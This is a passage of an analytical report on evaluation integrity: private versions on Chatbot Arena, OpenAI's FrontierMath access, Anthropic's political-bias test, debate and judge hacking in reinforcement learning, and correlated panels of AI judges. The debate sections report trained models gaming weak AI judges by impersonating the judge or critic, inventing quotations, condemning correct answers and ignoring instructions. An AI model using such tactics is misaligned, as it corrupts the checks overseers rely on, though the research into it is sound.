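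### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena) write their own prompts and vote between two anonymous models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that process images. Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, the small company Reka had one and academic laboratories had none. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

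Several of the researchers had a stake in the result too, because they worked for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of their own models appeared in fewer battles than its commercial rivals.

To measure the benefit of extra attempts, they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance alone would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, and this wider gap is less likely to be due to chance.

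Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of more attempts, but in one place their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another as about 50 points from 20. The organisers objected in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these figures depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. Their own simulation gave about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. A technical note on the dispute, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from real differences between versions, and argues that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job.

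The organisers are right that luck alone can't explain the larger figures. For the best of 20 versions to gain 50 points, the versions' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, but noise after 1,000 votes produces a standard deviation of only 11. Most of the gain would have to come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions. But a company that can use thousands of votes to find the version voters like best still has an advantage over one that has to guess.

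The version that voters like best may also differ from the one the public gets. In April 2025, Meta's entry under the name Llama 4 Maverick turned out to be an experimental version tuned to please human voters. The organisers said that Meta should have made this clearer, and that they would add the publicly available version and change their policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The two sides also disagree about whether all developers had the same opportunity. LMArena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues counted four for Cohere on the main leaderboard, all part of their experiment, and said they had learned of the practice only by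 talking to the organisers in November 2024. Even if any developer could use the policy, it favoured those that knew about it and could afford to build many versions.

#### Unequal exposure

Arena also showed some models to voters far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with a peak of 3.3% for a Reka model. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often, regardless of developer, to improve the experience for users. Extra battles do not in themselves raise a model's rating, and Arena reweights the votes to correct for unequal sampling. But extra battles make the rating more precise and give the developer more of the prompts that voters use.

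Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. LMArena accused them of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of the leaderboard rather than the 8.8% they had claimed. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding open-weight models brings Singh and colleagues' own total to 38.6%.

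It is less clear how much the data helps. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI grader instead of human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings closely match those from human votes, with a correlation of 98.6%. But two tests can rank existing models alike even if targeted training raises scores on one more than on the other. The experiment therefore shows that the data helps with Arena-style prompts, but not how much it would raise a model's leaderboard score.

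#### The rules in 2026

Arena has since adopted some of Singh and colleagues' five recommendations. The table compares the recommendations with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit beyond Arena's capacity |
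| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Arena may retire models that are outdated, unavailable, or both worse and dearer than others, with no quota for either group |
| Give more battles to models whose ratings are uncertain | Public models usually have equal chances, with some adjustments |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has therefore become more open about what it does with public models, but developers can still choose among private scores. The main protection is a "preliminary" label, which stays on the rating of any model tested anonymously before release until enough fresh votes arrive. LMArena originally proposed using the label only when a developer tested more than ten versions at once, and removing it after 2,000 fresh votes. The current rule applies to all developers but doesn't specify how many votes are needed.

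The rules for sampling have changed more. Under the policy LMArena (2025) published that September, models with higher scores appeared more often. The April version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) made equal sampling the norm. It also addressed the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a launch score for a model not yet on general release to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical. Arena removes the model if the public version differs. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test to avoid a bad score.

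Arena also corrects some biases in the votes. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias to its rating formula, much like the adjustments for length and style.

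Arena now depends financially on the AI developers whose models it rates. The Next Web (2026) reported that Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses. The service launched in September 2025, reached $30 million in annualised revenue within about three months, and had more than tripled that by June 2026. This doesn't show that paying customers get better ratings. Outsiders can check Arena's calculations using its public code and a sample of its data, but they can't check the private scores, where a favoured customer would benefit most.

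### Who sees the questions

In November 2024, the research nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had solved just over 25% of the problems, according to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the test.

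A month later, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the questions and solutions, except for the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's models, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the sponsorship and its written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch could have told the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, and it admitted that many did not know. TechCrunch's *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) quoted Carina Hong, a Stanford mathematics student, who said that six major contributors had been unaware of OpenAI's exclusive access and that most of them were not sure they would have taken part had they known.

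Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu said in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. One commenter there wanted the promise in writing, since a company takes a bigger legal risk by breaking a written commitment. Even a company that keeps such a promise can benefit from access to the problems by running many versions or settings of a model on them and announcing the best result, as in the ten-version example.

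When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in 2025, it scored only about 10%. There are more ordinary explanations for the low score than misuse. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different subset of the problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said the public model was different and smaller.

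#### What the held-out problems can detect

A better test of whether access helped is to compare a model's performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its performance on problems whose solutions OpenAI doesn't have. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro.

| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them back |
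|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 solved | 42% of 53 solved |
| Tier 4 (hardest) | 25% of 28 solved | 55% of 20 solved |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. The comparison gives no sign of cheating, but there are too few held-out problems to rule out a considerable advantage. The 95% interval for the ten-point gap in Tiers 1–3 runs from about −4 to 25 points. OpenAI also has the questions for the 53 held-out problems in those tiers and could work out the answers itself, whereas it has never had the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4. The held-out problems may also be easier or harder than the rest. Testing another company's models on the same sets would help show whether a gap comes from the problems' difficulty or from OpenAI's access.

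Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in a test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. OpenAI also paid Epoch for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. A sponsor that helps find errors could bias a test unintentionally, because if it rechecks the problems its own model failed, it will mainly find errors that lowered that model's score. Rechecking every problem, or a random sample, avoids this.

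#### Epoch's later arrangements

Epoch changed the terms for its next test, a set of unsolved mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes the pilot, which the charity Schmidt Sciences funded. Epoch sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions, and promises every buyer the same terms, with no exclusive access. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* adds that Epoch alone owns the test. When the test fully launched in July 2026, OpenAI was still the only buyer.

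Equal terms do not give companies equal access if only rich ones can pay. But private attempts matter less here than on Chatbot Arena, because a correct solution to an open problem is an achievement no matter how many attempts failed before it. Private attempts could still affect which company solves a problem first.

On its *Funders* page, Epoch AI also commits to disclosing sponsorship by AI companies and those companies' access to data, and says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before accepting a partner. The same page lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and states that Epoch invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. Disclosure does not remove these interests, but it lets readers take them into account, which they could not do when o3's score appeared.

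### A company that ranks its rivals

For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote the test, supplied the grader and ranked its own models against competitors'. It had a commercial reason to want its models to score well, since the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI" at the time (Fortune, 2025).

The test uses pairs of prompts that make similar requests from opposite political positions. One might ask for an essay arguing that a higher minimum wage helps workers, and the other for one arguing that it hurts them. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers and judges whether the model engaged equally well with the two requests, whether the answers acknowledge opposing views, and whether the model refused. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*.

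*Anthropic details how it measures Claude's wokeness* reported that the two Claude models scored 94% and 95% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, while GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 scored slightly higher than Claude, which makes it less likely that Anthropic designed the test simply to win.

A Claude model might still favour answers by Claude models, so Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 regrade the answers to a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two graders' scores are also not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic could use the probabilities behind Claude's verdicts but not those behind GPT-5's.

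A second grader can reveal a large bias that only the first has. With 250 prompts, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about three points, so this check could not reliably detect a bias of one or two points, which would be enough to reorder the top four. It also can't reveal bias in the topics, the wording of the prompts or the definition of even-handedness, because both graders share them. Anthropic trains Claude towards its own idea of even-handedness, for instance by rewarding answers that don't identify the model as conservative or liberal. If the test uses the same idea, Claude has in effect been trained for it and its rivals haven't, so Claude would have an advantage even with a perfectly impartial grader.

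Another company could reasonably define bias differently. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) noted that OpenAI had announced a month earlier that GPT-5 was less biased, on OpenAI's own test, than any of the company's previous models. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed way to define or measure political bias. It published its method in *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, so a rival can rerun the test with other topics or a different rubric. That would address the shared assumptions more directly than changing the grader.

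### The case for insiders

Despite these problems, excluding interested parties would often make evaluations worse. Outsiders need a developer's permission to test a model before its release, when they can still prevent harm. Good tests are also expensive. Epoch approached several funders before OpenAI provided the money and technical help for FrontierMath. Its main cost for the later set of unsolved problems was paying mathematicians. Philanthropic funders can sometimes pay instead. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22.7 million in October 2026.

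Developers may also know better how to get the most out of their models. If OpenAI's higher score for o3 came from more computing power and better software, Epoch's independent figure was a fair measure of the public product but understated what the technology could do. Such an understatement would be a serious mistake in a test for dangerous abilities.

Trust in an insider's report should depend on which result the insider would prefer. A developer's report that its own model failed a safety test is credible because it is embarrassing, but a report that the model passed needs outside confirmation. The case for insiders is weakest when a company ranks publicly available rival models, because an independent organiser could run the same comparison without special access.

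## Contestants trained against a biased judge

When a company tests 27 private versions of a model and publishes the one voters like best, it selects for whatever those voters reward, whether that is accuracy or bold type. Reinforcement learning does the same on a much larger scale. A model attempts many problems, a judge scores the attempts, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the judge is biased, some attempts will happen to benefit from the bias, and training will make similar attempts more likely.

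Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. Liu and colleagues told their models which rhetorical tricks to use and did not study whether training alone would produce them. Other experiments from 2026 show that it does, at least when the judge is also a language model.

### How training magnifies a bias

Suppose a model solves mathematics problems and earns one point whenever the judge accepts its solution. Let a be the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, w the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, and p the model's accuracy. Its average reward is

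reward = w + p(a − w).

The model gains a − w by getting a problem right instead of wrong, but it can also gain by raising w, which means getting the judge to accept more wrong solutions. The table uses invented figures for a model that solves 70% of its problems. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

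| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Average reward | Gain from 10 more points of accuracy | Correlation with truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 0.69 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| The model has learned to fool the judge | 90% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| A critic has learned to fool the judge | 40% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.035 | 0.35 |

Before training, the model would receive a reward of 0.90 if it solved every problem. It can receive 0.87 by fooling the judge, without solving any more problems. Once it fools the judge, losing ten points of accuracy lowers its reward by only 0.01, so training will reinforce any habit that gets slightly more solutions accepted, even if it makes the solutions worse.

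Buhl, Pfau and colleagues argue in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) that noise in the verdicts should not have this effect, because it cancels out over training.

Selection can produce the effect without any change to the model. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, took up to 20 attempts at each of ten coding questions and selected those that did best with a judge. The more attempts they selected from, the more often the judge approved the selected attempt and the less often that attempt was correct. Adding a critic's comments reversed the fall in accuracy, though the sample was very small.

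### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues measured judge hacking over a full course of training. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The model started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which wrote one critique of the solution before the judge decided. The solution writer's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remainder. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the model with an answer key instead of a judge.

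| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy held steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's correlation with the truth steadily fell. The correlation stayed stable for much longer with a critic.

Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key. The improvement is small, at two percentage points, and comes from only four training runs with a critic and three without. The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer who uses a judge for lack of an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and the reward they can see keeps rising.

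The transcripts show that, without a critic, the generator learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation, and by 60% almost all of them did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

A trick like this may be easier to learn than mathematics, because the same trick can work on every problem. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, skill at solving them carried over poorly to new problems, but skill at convincing the judge carried over fairly well.

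Changing the contestants' instructions had little effect by the end of training. One version told the critic to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early on but rarely did later, because conceding earned it no reward. When Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers, its incentives led it to learn to ignore the instruction, and it reached a similar peak accuracy.

Comparing answers in pairs, as many chatbot rankings do, did not help either. When the judge saw two solutions and picked the better one, the model learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time.

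### A neutral-looking rule that favoured the critic

Kenton and colleagues report that the generator's accuracy collapsed in the early runs without a word limit, where the critic came to dominate by writing at length. Under the formula, a and w are both close to zero when a judge rejects nearly everything, so the generator gains almost nothing by being right.

The lack of a length limit favoured the critic, even though it applied to both sides, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. The critic also wrote second, so it could fit its attack to the solution, while the generator had to prepare for every attack in advance.

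Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by setting a word limit for the critic but not for the generator's solution. They told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. Equal treatment had helped the wrong side to win, as it had when the moderator corrected both sides of the bridge debate by the same standard.

Under the cap, a critic may not have room to explain a subtle error clearly enough for a weaker judge to follow, so the judge could accept a flawed solution that a longer critique would have exposed. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, so there is no sign that the shorter ones did much harm here. However, a single wrong step can ruin a solution to a mathematics problem, and a critic can often point it out in a sentence. A critique of a research plan or a large program might need far more than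 150 words.

This judge left little room to relax the cap. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used more bold type and occasionally dominated the debate. The cap limited the critic's judge hacking but did not eliminate it, since even capped critics sometimes wrote in capital letters or insisted that a solution contained a catastrophic flaw.

Kenton and colleagues tolerate some of this because they discard the critic after training and keep only the generator's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. The comparison is reasonable as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones after hearing the critic. It also fails if the critic wins so reliably with unfounded objections that it stops looking for real errors.

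### When the critic exploits the judge

A similar experiment produced much more judge hacking by the critic. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B as both proposer and critic on competition mathematics, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In the longer of their two formats, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer responded, and the critic gave the final reply.

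After about 50 training steps in this format, the judge's verdicts were correct much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It also learned to agree with the proposer at first, then attack in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. A stronger judge showed the same trend, but more slowly and less severely.

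Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising. With the weaker judge, it ended up between the levels reached with consultancy and with training on verified answers. The last row of the invented table shows how this can happen. The critic has made the judge reject most correct solutions, but the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones, so the proposer still gains by being right. Wells and colleagues also measured each solution's reward against the average for eight attempts at the same problem. If the critic's harshness lowered all eight rewards by the same amount, it would not have affected what the proposer learned.

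A judge biased against one role can therefore still work for training, although it would be useless for deciding who won a particular debate. Debate's advantage over consultancy is tentative, because the published results come from a single random seed and Wells and colleagues spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy.

#### Explaining the difference

Wells and colleagues blame two features of their format. The critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, and it always spoke last. These features help to explain why critics exploit judges, but not why the results differed, because Kenton and colleagues' main experiment had both.

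Kenton and colleagues point instead to the difficulty of the problems. Before training, Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and check most of the solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting its private reasoning to 768 tokens. The model that Kenton and colleagues used still had much to learn about both solving and criticising. Their explanation is plausible because a critic that sees mostly correct solutions can seldom win honestly.

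Critique length may also matter. Wells and colleagues allowed debate turns of up to 768 tokens, or very roughly 575 words, nearly four times Kenton and colleagues' highest limit.

The judge's ability probably matters too. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed it. Letting the generator reply restored accuracy almost to the normal judge's level. In that format the generator had the last word, whereas Wells and colleagues gave it to the critic even when the proposer could reply. This somewhat supports their view that the last word matters, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to show which cause is most important.

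Evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, debate with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic. Gould and colleagues found that optimising the critic improved accuracy only slightly, and the gains could have been due to chance. If an untrained critic proved good enough, developers could avoid teaching it to exploit the judge.

An earlier experiment had more encouraging results for training both sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training consultants brought no such gain. Their debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, so the result is weaker evidence about a model that chooses its own answer.

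### Judges who endorse wrong answers

A critic can help train a model only if it improves the judge's verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic does this, without training any models. A stronger model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In consultancy, only the solver argued to the judge, defending its solution. In debate, a critic also argued to the judge and was free to agree with the solution.

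The table shows the gain in macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally so that a judge can't score well by accepting everything. It also shows how often, in a review of transcripts, judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked the solution, consultancy | Judge checked the solution, debate |
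|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. Neither of the last two results is statistically significant.

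Consultancy made judges more willing to accept any solution, right or wrong. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions than in consultancy, and rejected about as many correct ones. In the formula, w falls while a stays about the same, so a model would gain 0.07 to 0.10 more by getting a problem right. Accepting wrong solutions is especially harmful in training because it teaches the model to produce more like them. Not every judge was too generous, since Opus 4.5 tended to reject correct solutions before hearing any arguments.

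Debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither condition held in the last two pairs, where the judges often just summarised the two sides. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from those of general ability. A later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds mathematics problems and concludes that debate helps only if the judge is above some threshold of capability.

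A single critique provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument neither helped nor hurt. However, these critics had not been trained to win, and they mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, whereas the trained critics in the other two experiments attacked correct ones. A judge could therefore pass Elasky and colleagues' test before training begins, then become unreliable as the critic learns what persuades it.

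### Errors in recursive debates

Some answers are too long for a judge to check even with a critic's help. In a recursive debate, one side divides its answer into smaller claims and the other challenges one of them. They repeat this until they reach a claim that the judge can check directly.

A dishonest side can exploit this format without fooling the judge. *Debate update* reports experiments with human debaters in which a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest side may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) describes a version of this problem in which the dishonest side needs little computation while the honest side must solve an intractable problem. The paper's alternative protocol lets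 the honest side win with about as much computation as its opponent, under certain assumptions about stability.

The judge's own errors are another danger. Voudouris, Witte and Akata took up this problem for recursive debates in 2026, and a simple calculation shows why it is serious. Suppose an honest debater divides a correct answer into ten claims, each of those into ten, and each of those into ten again, and the judge is right about 99% of the resulting 1,000 small claims on average. If the debaters chose a claim at random, the honest side would win 99% of the time. But if the errors occur independently, the chance that the judge is right about all 1,000 is about 0.004%. An opponent who knows where the judge errs can therefore almost always find a true claim that the judge will reject.

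An opponent that exploits the judge's errors needs detailed knowledge of the judge. Training can supply this knowledge by rewarding every successful challenge. A real judge's errors probably cluster by subject, so some answers would be safe from challenge and others would contain many weak points. UK AISI proposes a protocol in which the honest side wins if it has an argument that holds up despite a small share of wrong verdicts.

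Adding levels to a debate can weaken the incentive to be honest even when the final check is perfect. In the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the chance of catching a wrong answer is ρ^(−d), where d is the number of levels and ρ limits how sensitive each answer is to errors in the level below. With ρ = 2 and ten levels, the chance is about one in a thousand. A true answer would then win only about 0.1 percentage points more often than a false one, so even a slight bias in the judge towards some kinds of false answer could make dishonesty the better strategy.

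## Panels of judges: when more judges help and when they share the error

In the recursive debate above, a judge who was right about 99% of small claims had a 0.004% chance of being right about all 1,000. If three such judges voted by majority and erred independently, the verdict on a claim would be wrong only when at least two of them misjudged it, and the chance of getting every claim right would rise to 74%.

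The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785. His jury theorem concerns judges who choose between two answers, vote independently and are each right with the same probability p. Larger panels are right more often if p is above one half, with accuracy approaching 100%, and wrong more often if p is below one half. A panel of three is right when all three judges are right, with probability p³, or when exactly two are, with probability 3p²(1 − p). For p = 0.6, these add up to 64.8%, and a panel of seven is right 71.0% of the time.

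Real judges tend to be wrong about the same cases. Suppose each judge's error has variance σ², and any two judges' errors have a correlation of ρ. Each error then behaves like the sum of a part that all the judges share, with variance ρσ², and a part of the judge's own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n judges shrinks only the second part, so the variance of the panel's average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

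Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI models. At that level, averaging even an unlimited number of judges would leave 39% of a single judge's error variance. The table shows how this correlation affects majority votes, assuming it arises because the chance that a judge is right varies from question to question.

| Judges, each right 60% of the time | Independent | Correlation of 0.39 |
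|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 61.3% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 62.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 62.8% |

A panel of correlated judges, however large, does worse than three independent judges. In the recursive debate, the same correlation would cut the panel's chance of judging all 1,000 claims correctly from 74% to 0.06%.

The variance formula covers errors that differ from case to case. If all the judges also share the same constant bias, adding judges does not reduce it, just as adding matches did not.

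### Panels of AI models

The common practice of grading with several small models comes largely from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). Its panel combined Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and cost a seventh to an eighth as much as GPT-4. On three sets of factual questions, the panel's agreement with people (Cohen's κ) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. Much of the gap on the first set came from GPT-4's instructions, because telling it not to overthink raised its κ from 0.63 to 0.73. Haiku alone came within 0.014 of the panel on the first two sets and beat it on the third.

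The panel had a clearer advantage in treating contestants alike. Verga and colleagues compared the accuracy each grader reported for several models on harder questions with the accuracy human graders reported. The standard deviation of the gap across models was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5. This is a useful measure of favouritism, since a grader that overrates every contestant equally favours none of them. Averaging three graders' scores also cuts the effect of one grader's bias towards its own model family to a third. But a contestant whose family is not on the panel is still at a disadvantage against a rival whose family is.

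Averaging gives little protection against a grader that fails badly. On a panel of nine that scores answers out of ten, one grader who awards ten points instead of one raises the average by a full point. *RoPoLL* (Acharya and Pan, 2026) replaces the average with estimates that resist outliers, as the median does. These estimates did better than the average against every kind of biased grader tested, while the average did best when the errors were only ordinary noise. But a median can't help if most of the panel is biased in the same direction.

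Kohli's experiment suggests that this is common. The nine models, from seven families, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 67.5% for its average member and 71.8% for its best. The panel is therefore useful mainly to an organiser who doesn't know which judge is best.

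Dividing n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's. Kohli's panel of nine was equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, and at this correlation no panel could be equivalent to more than 2.6. A panel of independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges.

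The shared errors also leaned towards finding contradictions. All nine models were wrong about 51 pairs, and in about half of these cases they saw a contradiction where most people saw none. In a debate over whether a witness had contradicted herself, this bias would favour the accuser, and a majority vote would not remove it.

Some correlation between judges' errors is inevitable because certain questions are hard for every judge. Kohli allowed for this by grouping questions by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained at most about a third of the shortfall on any of the three datasets. People's disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard, so the true share may be larger.

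Judges from different companies still shared errors. The errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the 0.44 between two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation, and weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

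Repeated verdicts from one model are even less independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models, which makes five verdicts equivalent to barely more than one independent verdict. For MiniMax models the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five verdicts equivalent to about 1.3. Predictions of such panels' accuracy that assumed independence were off by 8 to 9 percentage points on typical tests, while predictions from a formula that allowed for the correlation were off by less than one point.

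Other recent comparisons suggest that adding models helps little. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) formed every panel of three from their five best small judges, and majority voting added only 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89.5%. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel reliably beat the best single judge. On 82 of 83 questions where a cheap decision model was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. The models may also have agreed because some of the answer keys are wrong.

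### Voting and discussion

Judges can vote separately or discuss the case first. Carro and colleagues compared the two methods using their debates about science and technology. To study voting by people, they sorted 216 participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, then combined the answers each participant had already given alone.

The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% after them. Weighting each vote by the voter's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a gain of only two groups out of 72 at each stage. The weighted vote had the highest final accuracy of any human protocol in the study.

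Most of this improvement came from the debates, since individual members improved by 13 points. Voting amplified the change, as Condorcet's theorem predicts, because it makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong and more accurate when they are usually right. The 324 people from whom Carro and colleagues drew the groups were right 58.6% of the time after the debates. Three independent judges with that accuracy, deciding by majority vote, would be right 62.8% of the time. The groups' accuracy was almost exactly the same, although with 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points.

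Discussion made people more confident but no more accurate. After reading a debate, 127 participants discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. When people discussed the debate with two AI models instead, their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but that increase could be due to chance.

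#### Copies and mixed panels

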